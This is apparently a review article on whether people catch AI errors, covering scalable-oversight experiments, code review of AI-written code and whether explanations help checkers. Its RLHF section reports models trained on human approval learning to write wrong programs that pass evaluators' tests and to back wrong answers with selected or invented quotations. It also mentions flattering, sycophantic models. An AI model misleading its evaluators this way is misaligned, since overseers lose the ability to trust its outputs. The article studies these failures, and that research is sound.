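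On the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, people eventually favoured the right answer 72 times, which implies a false acceptance rate of about 62 percent. Their overall accuracy was 71 percent, so they must have accepted about 82 percent of the right answers. These two rates give a d′ of about 0.6, almost the same as for the imaginary checker who accepted 80 percent of errors. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several of its replies, or both.

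### An earlier study with better results

These experiments followed a more encouraging one. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, a problem known as scalable oversight. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without an AI model to talk to. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a short story of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

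| | Exam questions, alone | Exam questions, with model | Story questions, alone | Story questions, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 57% | 75% | 49% | 77% |
| Average confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |

The model alone was wrong on 43 percent of the exam questions and 41 percent of the story questions. More elaborate prompts reduced these error rates to about 34 and 33 percent, but people working with the model still did better.

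Most of their extra confidence was justified. Participants had been underconfident on the story questions when working alone, but with the model their average confidence nearly matched their accuracy. On the exam questions, they became slightly overconfident. However, Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers to each question into a single vote, weighted by confidence. When the vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, it was right on only 81 percent of exam questions and 88 percent of story questions. Some of these confident errors may have been false claims participants accepted from the model, and others may have been their own mistakes.

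Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to find out how participants had outperformed the model. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The researchers suspect that people often answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer otherwise.

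Participants could have scored as well as they did with the model without spotting any of its errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Suppose they knew 43 percent of the answers and guessed among the four choices on the rest. They would then score 57 percent on their own, as they did. If they instead took the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57 percent of those questions, they would score 75 percent, which was their actual score with the model.

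That doesn't prove they used this strategy. The model may have been worse on the questions people found hard, in which case people must have contributed something more. Shorter conversations may also have ended in more right answers simply because their questions were easier.

Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy on the story questions. Participants hadn't had time to read the story, so they could seldom answer from their own knowledge, but they had the text in front of them. Some asked the model for a quotation to support its answer, then searched the story for it. A checker can do this without knowing more than the model, as long as they have a source in which the answer can be found.

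As models improve, people gain less from answering what they know and deferring to the model on the rest, because there are fewer questions that only they can answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right on 69 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent for the majority vote of several lay people. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. The best method they tried for deciding whose answer to use gained only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. These figures measure accuracy, not how confident people were when they accepted the model's errors.

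### Training a model on human approval

Training can also make a model's errors harder to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong output, this training makes the model more likely to produce it.

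Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice by having people evaluate two models' outputs from before and after such training. Ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test inputs. Another 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. For these questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgments of the same kind of answer and the other on ratings of chatbots in general.

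| | Judgments that were wrong, before training | Judgments that were wrong, after | False acceptance rate, before | False acceptance rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The training hardly changed how often the models were right. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators did not become less careful. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

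The programs show how the training had this effect. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem, even if it would have failed others.

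After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes evaluators looked for, and they were harder to read, which led evaluators to rely more on testing. On the questions about texts, the model learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to support them with selected or invented quotations.

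When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding what looks right to people, rather than from further training itself.

Evaluators also rated their confidence as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. On questions about texts, they approved more wrong answers with 100 percent confidence after the chatbot was trained. On programming problems, the increase was mainly in wrong programs that they approved with 75 percent confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that evaluators hesitated to call any program free of bugs because they knew the problems were hard.

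They describe these confidence results as preliminary. Their payments for judging programs also gave evaluators a reason to overstate their confidence. At 100 percent confidence, a correct judgment paid $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75 percent, the payments were $4 and $2. An evaluator who thought she had an even chance of being right could therefore expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75 percent. Evaluators still chose 75 percent often, which suggests that many had real doubts about the programs they approved. Payments for the text questions did not depend on confidence, so the increase in complete certainty there is harder to dismiss.

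Other evidence supports part of this mechanism. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Training models on these preferences sometimes made them less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. These findings show that people can reward agreeable answers over accurate ones, but they do not measure whether checkers miss more errors as a result.

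Wen and colleagues used small models, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their evaluators worked under tight time limits. Ten evaluators judged the programs, and the increase in wrong judgments was only just statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't show how large the effect would be in a current chatbot. The remedy it suggests is easier to apply to some tasks than others. A developer can reward a model for writing programs that pass a thorough set of tests, instead of the few that a person would think of. But the reward for answering a question about contract law may have to depend entirely on somebody's opinion of the answer.

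## Do software developers notice errors in AI-written code?

Programmers have an advantage over most other checkers because they can run what they are checking. Many software teams also require a second person to look at the code. A developer submits a set of proposed edits, called a pull request, and a reviewer decides whether to merge it into the shared code. The reviewer sees a title, a description, the lines added or removed, and usually the results of automated tests. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from public projects, with a median of 189 changed lines. They chose half of them because reviewers had missed a bug that surfaced later.

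A test runs the code on an example input and compares the result with the correct one, so passing shows only that the code works on the inputs tested. The wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment often passed every test the evaluators wrote. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes logical bugs, in which code runs but gives incorrect results.

Samsonau (2026) gives examples from scientific programs in *scicode-lint*. A predictive model should be tested on data that played no part in its training. If researchers rescale all their data using the overall average before setting the test data aside, information about the test data leaks into the training, and the model can look more accurate than it is. The program doesn't crash, and the researchers were hoping for a high score, so they have little reason to look for a mistake.

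Security flaws are even harder to notice by running the code, because attackers look for unusual inputs that make the program misbehave, and ordinary users may never enter them.

### A function that looks safe

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers for a Python function that opens files in a folder called "/safedir" and nowhere else. An AI assistant might suggest something like this:

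```python
def open_safe_file(path):
    """Open a file only if it is inside /safedir."""
    if not path.startswith("/safedir/"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The name and the comment both describe the function as safe, and the code visibly runs a check before opening any file. It is short enough to read in a few seconds. The slash after "safedir" keeps out a neighbouring folder called "/safedir-old", which suggests the author thought about edge cases. A reviewer who tries one permitted file and one forbidden file gets the right result both times.

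| Path | What should happen | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | The file opens | The file opens |
| /etc/passwd | Refusal | Refusal |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | Refusal | The system's list of user accounts opens |

In a file path, ".." means "go up one folder", so the third path starts with "/safedir" but leads outside it. Testing any such path would reveal the flaw. The usual fix is to work out where the path really leads before comparing it with "/safedir", which also handles links inside the folder that point elsewhere.

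A reviewer who doesn't know about ".." has no reason to try the third path, and reading the function more slowly wouldn't help. She could reasonably feel more confident after two successful tests, though neither could have exposed this flaw.

### The first evidence of misplaced confidence

In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 33 people had an AI assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 did not. Both groups could search the internet. Most were university students, and only 15 percent were professionals. They knew that the tasks concerned security and had up to two hours. The analysis covered five tasks:

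| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only in "/safedir" | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On the "/safedir" task, the assistant's code often checked the start of the path but not where it led. On the database task, 36 percent of people with the assistant wrote code that let an attacker insert commands into the database through the name field, compared with 7 percent of people without it.

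These percentages describe people's finished code. They can't be read as false acceptance rates because Perry and colleagues did not report what share of the assistant's suggestions was insecure. The comparison group was small, so 21 percent means three people. After adjusting for security training, student status and programming experience, the odds of a secure solution across all the tasks were about half as high with the assistant. But if the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time.

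On every task in the experiment, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. Only two people without the assistant wrote insecure encryption code, so the gap between these averages is weak evidence.

People who trusted the assistant more also tended to write less secure code. On the "/safedir" task, those with insecure solutions rated their trust in it to write secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions. Trust may have made people less careful, or catching mistakes may have lowered their trust, as with Skitka's students.

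### What changed with newer models

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, ran a similar experiment with 44 professional developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Participants were told that the researchers would evaluate their code for security. For each task, 22 developers used Copilot and 22 worked without AI.

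| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs, connection task | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Working programs, Gmail task | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Developer agreed that the solution was secure, connection task | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Developer agreed that the solution was secure, Gmail task | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |

Across the two tasks, developers agreed or strongly agreed that their solution was secure in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and in 31 of 44 without it. Misplaced confidence was therefore common, but Copilot did not measurably add to it. Few studies of programmers come this close to measuring confident false acceptance, although the developers were judging their own finished work rather than someone else's.

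The standard was strict. For example, no program for the connection task verified that the server's certificate belonged to the server it had contacted, a step the programmer had to add by hand. Since every program failed, the study could not have shown that Copilot made fully secure programs rarer. It could still have detected an increase in particular flaws, but there was none.

Only two developers deliberately raised security in their messages to Copilot. When the researchers later asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices", it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42 percent of the missing server checks. On the Gmail task, it did not mention several of the flaws. A developer who had asked for this review and fixed everything it raised could still have wrongly believed the code was secure.

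A larger experiment also found no sign that AI made code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build part of a website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Among developers whose programs worked, security scores averaged 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version. The differences were not statistically significant, and more experienced programmers scored higher in every group. About 40 percent of programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those written with it. But over 90 percent of programs in every group would let another website send requests in a user's name.

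Jost and colleagues did not measure how sure the developers were that their code was secure, or what share of Gemini's suggestions were insecure. One participant, however, said they knew too little about security to tell whether Gemini's code was insecure.

Overall, the more recent experiments do not support the claim that people write less secure code with AI. Participants in Mousavi and colleagues' study were often sure that insecure code was secure, but they were just as likely to be sure of code they had written without AI.

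### Reviewing code with an AI's comments alongside

In those experiments, people wrote code with an AI's help. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied code review instead. They had 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, review short programs, each with one to seven planted problems. The developers did some reviews from scratch. They started others from a review written by GPT-4, which they could edit, add to or delete. For the rest, they were given a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI's work.

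| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, 1–5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews helped developers report more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the planted problems as more serious on average than the extra ones from GPT-4's reviews. But about 70 percent of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain rather than wrong. GPT-4 missed one of the real bugs, a conversion to base 16 that used base 8.

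GPT-4's reviews already contained an average of 42 percent of the planted problems, and the developers added very few. If they had found the rest at the same rate as developers working without an AI review, they would have reached about 71 percent. The problems that GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find, which would explain part of this shortfall. But the developers also tended to comment on the same lines as GPT-4. Reviews that started from GPT-4's covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for reviews written from scratch. The radiologists who missed more of the cancers that their software had left unmarked may have narrowed their search in a similar way.

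Tufano and colleagues found that developers kept an average of 89 percent of the problems GPT-4 reported. Many of those problems were valid, and the researchers did not report how many were wrong, so the 89 percent is not a false acceptance rate.

The developers were about as confident in their reviews with GPT-4's help as without it, although they typically missed half of the planted problems. The small differences in confidence could easily be due to chance, since there were only 24 reviews in each condition. Each confidence rating covered a whole review rather than a particular piece of code.

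AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. The best one Yang and colleagues tested flagged the known bug in its first five comments on 71.9 percent of pull requests. A developer who starts from such a review will have more of the bugs already marked, but may still search less carefully for the rest.

### What happens to AI-written pull requests

Coding agents are AI systems that can complete a programming task and submit the pull request themselves. Public projects record who reviewed each of these changes and what happened afterwards, but not how confident the reviewers were.

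*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the merged pull requests from AI agents in mid-2025 had no recorded human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people. But in 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had set it the task. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's; if not, it gets less.

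Reviewers of AI-written code may become less thorough over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. They approved 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the later half. Their average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that approval of agents' work still rose with a reviewer's experience after allowing for the date or the size of the change.

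*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had set out to double its developers' output using AI. By April 2026 it had nearly done so, and about 90 percent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not need to undo or fix merged changes more often.

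In public projects, pull requests from AI agents were corrected after merging more often than those from people. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific earlier one. Within 30 days of merging, 4.5 percent of agents' pull requests received such a fix. In a comparison of agents and people over the same period, the figures were 3.7 percent for agents and 2.3 percent for people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents.

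The 4.5 percent figure is closest to a false trust rate, but it is probably too low because it leaves out errors that took longer than 30 days to fix or that nobody noticed. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code-scanning program on 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents and concluded that merging was not a reliable sign of quality, although most of the problems it found concerned maintainability.

The figure is also weak evidence of how well people review, since many of the agents' changes had no human review. Calculating a false acceptance rate would require knowing how many faulty changes reviewers rejected. The pull requests date from 2025 or earlier, so the rate may be different for current agents.

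### Why a high approval rate does not show carelessness

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers notice errors. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. One reads carefully, rejects all 100 faulty changes and approves the rest. The other rejects every tenth change without reading any of them. Both approve 90 percent of the changes, but the second approves about 90 of the faulty ones. The same problem arises when a coding agent asks its user for permission to run commands. If nearly all of the commands are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them.

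A rising approval rate is ambiguous for the same reason. The agents that Yu and colleagues studied received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved. They acknowledge this but think habit is a better explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more changes while inspecting them just as closely, whereas the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

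But comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to say about it, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The time before a review is a poor measure too. Its median rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but the changes probably spent most of that time in a queue.

The company's steady rate of later fixes is some evidence that quick approvals did not let many more errors through. However, the company had also introduced automated reviewers, which may have caught errors that people would have missed. To find out whether the human reviewers had become less careful, the company would need to know how many faulty changes they received, for example by deliberately inserting some errors.

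### Distrust in surveys and checking in practice

Developers often say they don't trust AI. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, which Gao and colleagues cite, 46 percent distrusted AI output and 33 percent trusted it, while 84 percent used AI tools or planned to. These figures measure trust in AI output in general, not confidence in particular pieces of code.

Developers who distrust AI-written code don't necessarily read it closely. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. About 73 percent ran the code and checked the output, 66 percent traced its logic in their heads and 27 percent used unit tests, which test small parts of a program separately. Running the code is a sensible way to check whether it does its job, but the "/safedir" function would pass unless the developer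 happened to try a path containing "..".

All but one of the 116 had at some point accepted AI-written code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. The experience is therefore widespread among them, but this figure doesn't measure how often it happens. Someone who has accepted thousands of suggestions may remember only one or two such bugs. Experienced programmers have also approved faulty code written by colleagues.

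Developers also don't always treat accepting a suggestion as a final decision. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but kept only 52 percent of them. Some developers may accept code provisionally, intending to test or rewrite it later. Counting those first acceptances as approvals would make these developers look more trusting than they are.

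## Do explanations help a checker find errors?

The comment in the "/safedir" function, "Open a file only if it is inside /safedir", is a short explanation of the code below it. The comment is false, but a reviewer who read it might feel that she understood the function. Chatbots, coding agents and medical software now often give reasons for their outputs, partly so that people can check those outputs. Reasons can expose a mistake if a step in the reasoning is plainly wrong, but they can also make a wrong output more convincing.

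### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002 for people's tendency to overrate their understanding of how things work. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe how they demonstrated it:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
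2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as how a zipper or a can opener works.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, saying how each step causes the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower, by about half a standard deviation in two of the original studies. These ratings measure how well people feel they understand something. The participants had no automated outputs to check, so there is no error rate or false acceptance rate.

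Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Ordinary overconfidence should inflate all of these ratings about equally, so it does not explain the difference. Someone who tries to name a country's capital finds out at once whether she can, but it is harder to tell whether an explanation of how a zipper works is complete. People may also mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works.

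Expertise doesn't necessarily protect against the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. A specialist who checks an AI's work in her own field may therefore be at some risk of the same illusion.

The usual account of the second rating is that people discover specific gaps in their knowledge when they write an explanation. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by also asking people to re-rate things they had not explained. In the second and third experiments, some participants copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

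| Average fall in rated understanding (7-point scale) | The thing explained | Other things | After copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | – |
| Experiment 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who had tried to explain a zipper also felt they knew less about how snow forms. They can't have discovered gaps in their knowledge of snow by writing about zippers, so the exercise seems to have made them more modest in general. People's ratings of their own knowledge also dropped after copying, so part of the drop had nothing to do with explaining.

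One possible remedy is to make checkers explain an output before they approve it. But if explaining makes people less confident about everything, checkers might doubt correct outputs as much as wrong ones. Meyers and colleagues did not test this, because their participants had nothing to approve.

### Feeling that one understands an AI

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to AI. Their participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, acted as private lenders on a loan website. A statistical model predicted each applicant's risk of default. Participants saw 16 applications in a spreadsheet, with cells shaded red for facts that raised the applicant's predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

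Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online by themselves. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

| | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
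| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better. But on the test, which mostly asked what the model would predict for new applicants, they averaged only 2.66 correct answers out of 8. The other group averaged 2.85, and guessing would have averaged 1.86. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show whether the explanations taught people anything.

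Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only in the group with a moderator. Those participants spent about 11 minutes writing, while the online participants spent less than 7. The online group's ratings stayed high until people saw their scores. The later drop shows that the earlier ratings were too high, although it is sensible to lower a rating after getting 5 of 8 questions wrong.

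The researchers chose the 16 applications so that half of the model's predictions were wrong, but they did not ask participants to find the wrong ones. The study therefore measured participants' sense of understanding, not whether they accepted wrong predictions. Someone could learn exactly how a model reaches its predictions and still not know which are wrong.

Chatbots may make people more overconfident in their own understanding. *Overconfidence without Understanding* compared three groups of university students, 102 in total. One group put four questions to a version of ChatGPT that gave prepared answers, another read the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The students then predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations, and rated them. The gap between prediction and later self-rating was largest in the chatbot group, which also wrote less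 accurate explanations than the group that read the texts directly. Each group had only about 34 students, so the result needs repeating. The study also tested what students learned from the texts, not whether they would have noticed a mistake in them.

People may have this illusion because they mistake information they can easily get for information they know, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests about both search engines and AI. But this would not explain why the chatbot group did worse than the readers, unless a text people ask for feels more like their own knowledge than one they are given.

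The format of an explanation can also change how well people think they understand a system without changing how well they actually understand it. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 people predicted the output of software that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. They thought the software was more predictable when it highlighted the words that had influenced it than when it showed the same information as a bar chart, but they predicted its output no better. When the researchers added randomness to the software, people predicted its output less accurately but did not think it was any less predictable.

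Schuff and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may be responsible. Anyone can judge whether a sentence sounds positive, so participants may have assumed that the software did it the same way they do. If so, checkers may be especially likely to overestimate how well they understand an AI that does a familiar task.

### Arguments for and against an answer

To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to ask them to accept or reject particular answers. Palod and colleagues did this with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of an explanation but could seldom solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct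 judgment.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an argument, written by another model, that the answer was right, and the fifth saw that model's arguments both for and against the answer.

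| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted (false acceptance rate) | Right answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.16 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 0.39 |
| Answer and supporting argument | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.44 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.54 |

The d′ column follows from the two acceptance rates. The paper also gives each group's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half of the answers were wrong, these offer another way to calculate the false acceptance rate:

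False acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

This gives about 53 percent for the answer alone, 55 percent with the trace, 52 percent with the summary, 58 percent with the supporting argument and 47 percent with arguments for and against. These figures differ slightly from the table, probably because of how the researchers pooled the answers, but the differences are enough to reverse the order of the answer-alone and trace groups. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that the trace made people accept more wrong answers.

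Palod and colleagues go further, calling reasoning traces and supporting arguments "persuasive but not informative" and describing arguments for and against as the only condition that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. "Persuasive but not informative" fits the supporting argument's effect on wrong answers, which people accepted slightly more often when they saw it. But people who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments for and against, and the two groups' d′ is nearly equal.

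People who saw both sides accepted fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, than people who saw the trace. This doesn't mean that they were better at finding errors, but it would be a good reason to show both sides where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong rejection.

The samples are also too small to settle the question. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups' false acceptance rates has a margin of error of about 14 points. People who saw both sides had a false acceptance rate 7 points lower than people who saw the answer alone, a difference of about seven judgments. Chance could easily produce that difference, or the 11-point gap between people who saw both sides and people who saw the supporting argument. Reliably detecting a 7-point difference would take roughly 185 people per group.

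The gap between how often checkers accepted right answers with the trace and with the answer alone is harder to attribute to chance. But it is the largest gap among many possible comparisons, and four judgments by the same person are not independent evidence.

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The paper's figures make it possible to calculate false acceptance rates separately for the explanations that people found helpful and the ones they did not:

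| | Share of explanations rated helpful | False acceptance rate when rated helpful | False acceptance rate when not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 57% | 84% | 22% |
| Summary of the trace | 64% | 71% | 18% |
| Supporting argument | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 45% | 50% |

People accepted 84 percent of the model's wrong answers when they felt that the trace had helped them understand the model. Because they rated the trace after judging the answer, there are two possible reasons for this. A feeling of understanding may have led them to approve errors, as the illusion of explanatory depth would suggest, but people who spotted a mistake, or simply disbelieved the answer, might also have called the trace unhelpful for that reason.

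Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment, but Palod and colleagues do not report how confident people were when they accepted wrong answers. The study therefore shows how often people accepted wrong answers, but not how often they did so confidently.

Palod and colleagues' findings on the supporting argument fit earlier research. They cite a 2021 study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Gagan Bansal and others, which found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right.

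### Missing steps and a confident tone

An explanation can also contain mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation with a short description, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a chain of reasoning for that verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong according to the labels in the source dataset.

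The researchers started with sound reasoning and edited some of it to leave out an important step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. Each participant said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
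|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and fabrications, but about 60 percent failed to notice a missing step. This is understandable, since a contradiction is visible on the page, whereas readers have to know what belongs in an argument to see that something is missing. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in AI models' unedited reasoning.

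These percentages are not false acceptance rates, because the reasoning can be flawed when the verdict is right, and vice versa. They also don't measure how sure people were. On moral questions, a participant who agreed with a "wrong" verdict may simply have disagreed with the people who labelled the situation.

People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29). Park and colleagues take this to mean that people who like a conclusion don't examine the reasoning behind it. But participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may also have led them to disagree with the verdict.

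The researchers also randomly varied the tone, using words such as "definitely" and "obviously" in the confident version and "likely" and "suggests" in the neutral one. The confident tone multiplied the odds that a participant would report an error by about 0.6. If 66 of 100 people reported an error in the neutral version, about 54 would report it in the confident version. But the tone barely changed people's agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

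The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people reluctant to report errors in either, without making real flaws harder to see.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Explanations may help checkers find errors by making answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and others argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and that an explanation reduces false acceptance if it makes checking easy enough. They tested this with mazes. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see whether it goes through a wall. Explanations reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

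A checker at work faces the same choice. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten, each wrong approval takes an hour to fix, and redoing the task takes 20 minutes. Accepting everything leads to an average of 6 minutes of fixing per output, so redoing the work would waste time. If an explanation allows a 2-minute check that catches eight out of ten errors, the check saves an average of 4.8 minutes of fixing per output and is worth doing. If working through the explanation took 10 minutes, the checker would do better to skip it and accept the answer.

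On this account, many experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not make checking easier. *In Search of Verifiability* similarly argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Explanations that sound equally good for right and wrong answers may change how many answers a checker approves, but they do not help her choose which to reject.

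Palod and colleagues' results partly fit this view. On problems participants said they could not solve, they judged 46.7 percent of answers correctly with the answer alone, 58.9 percent with the trace, and 56.7 percent with arguments for and against. On problems whose answer they knew immediately, they judged 80 percent correctly with no explanation, so an explanation had little room to help. But these subgroups are even smaller, and people who can't solve a problem often can't check someone else's solution either.

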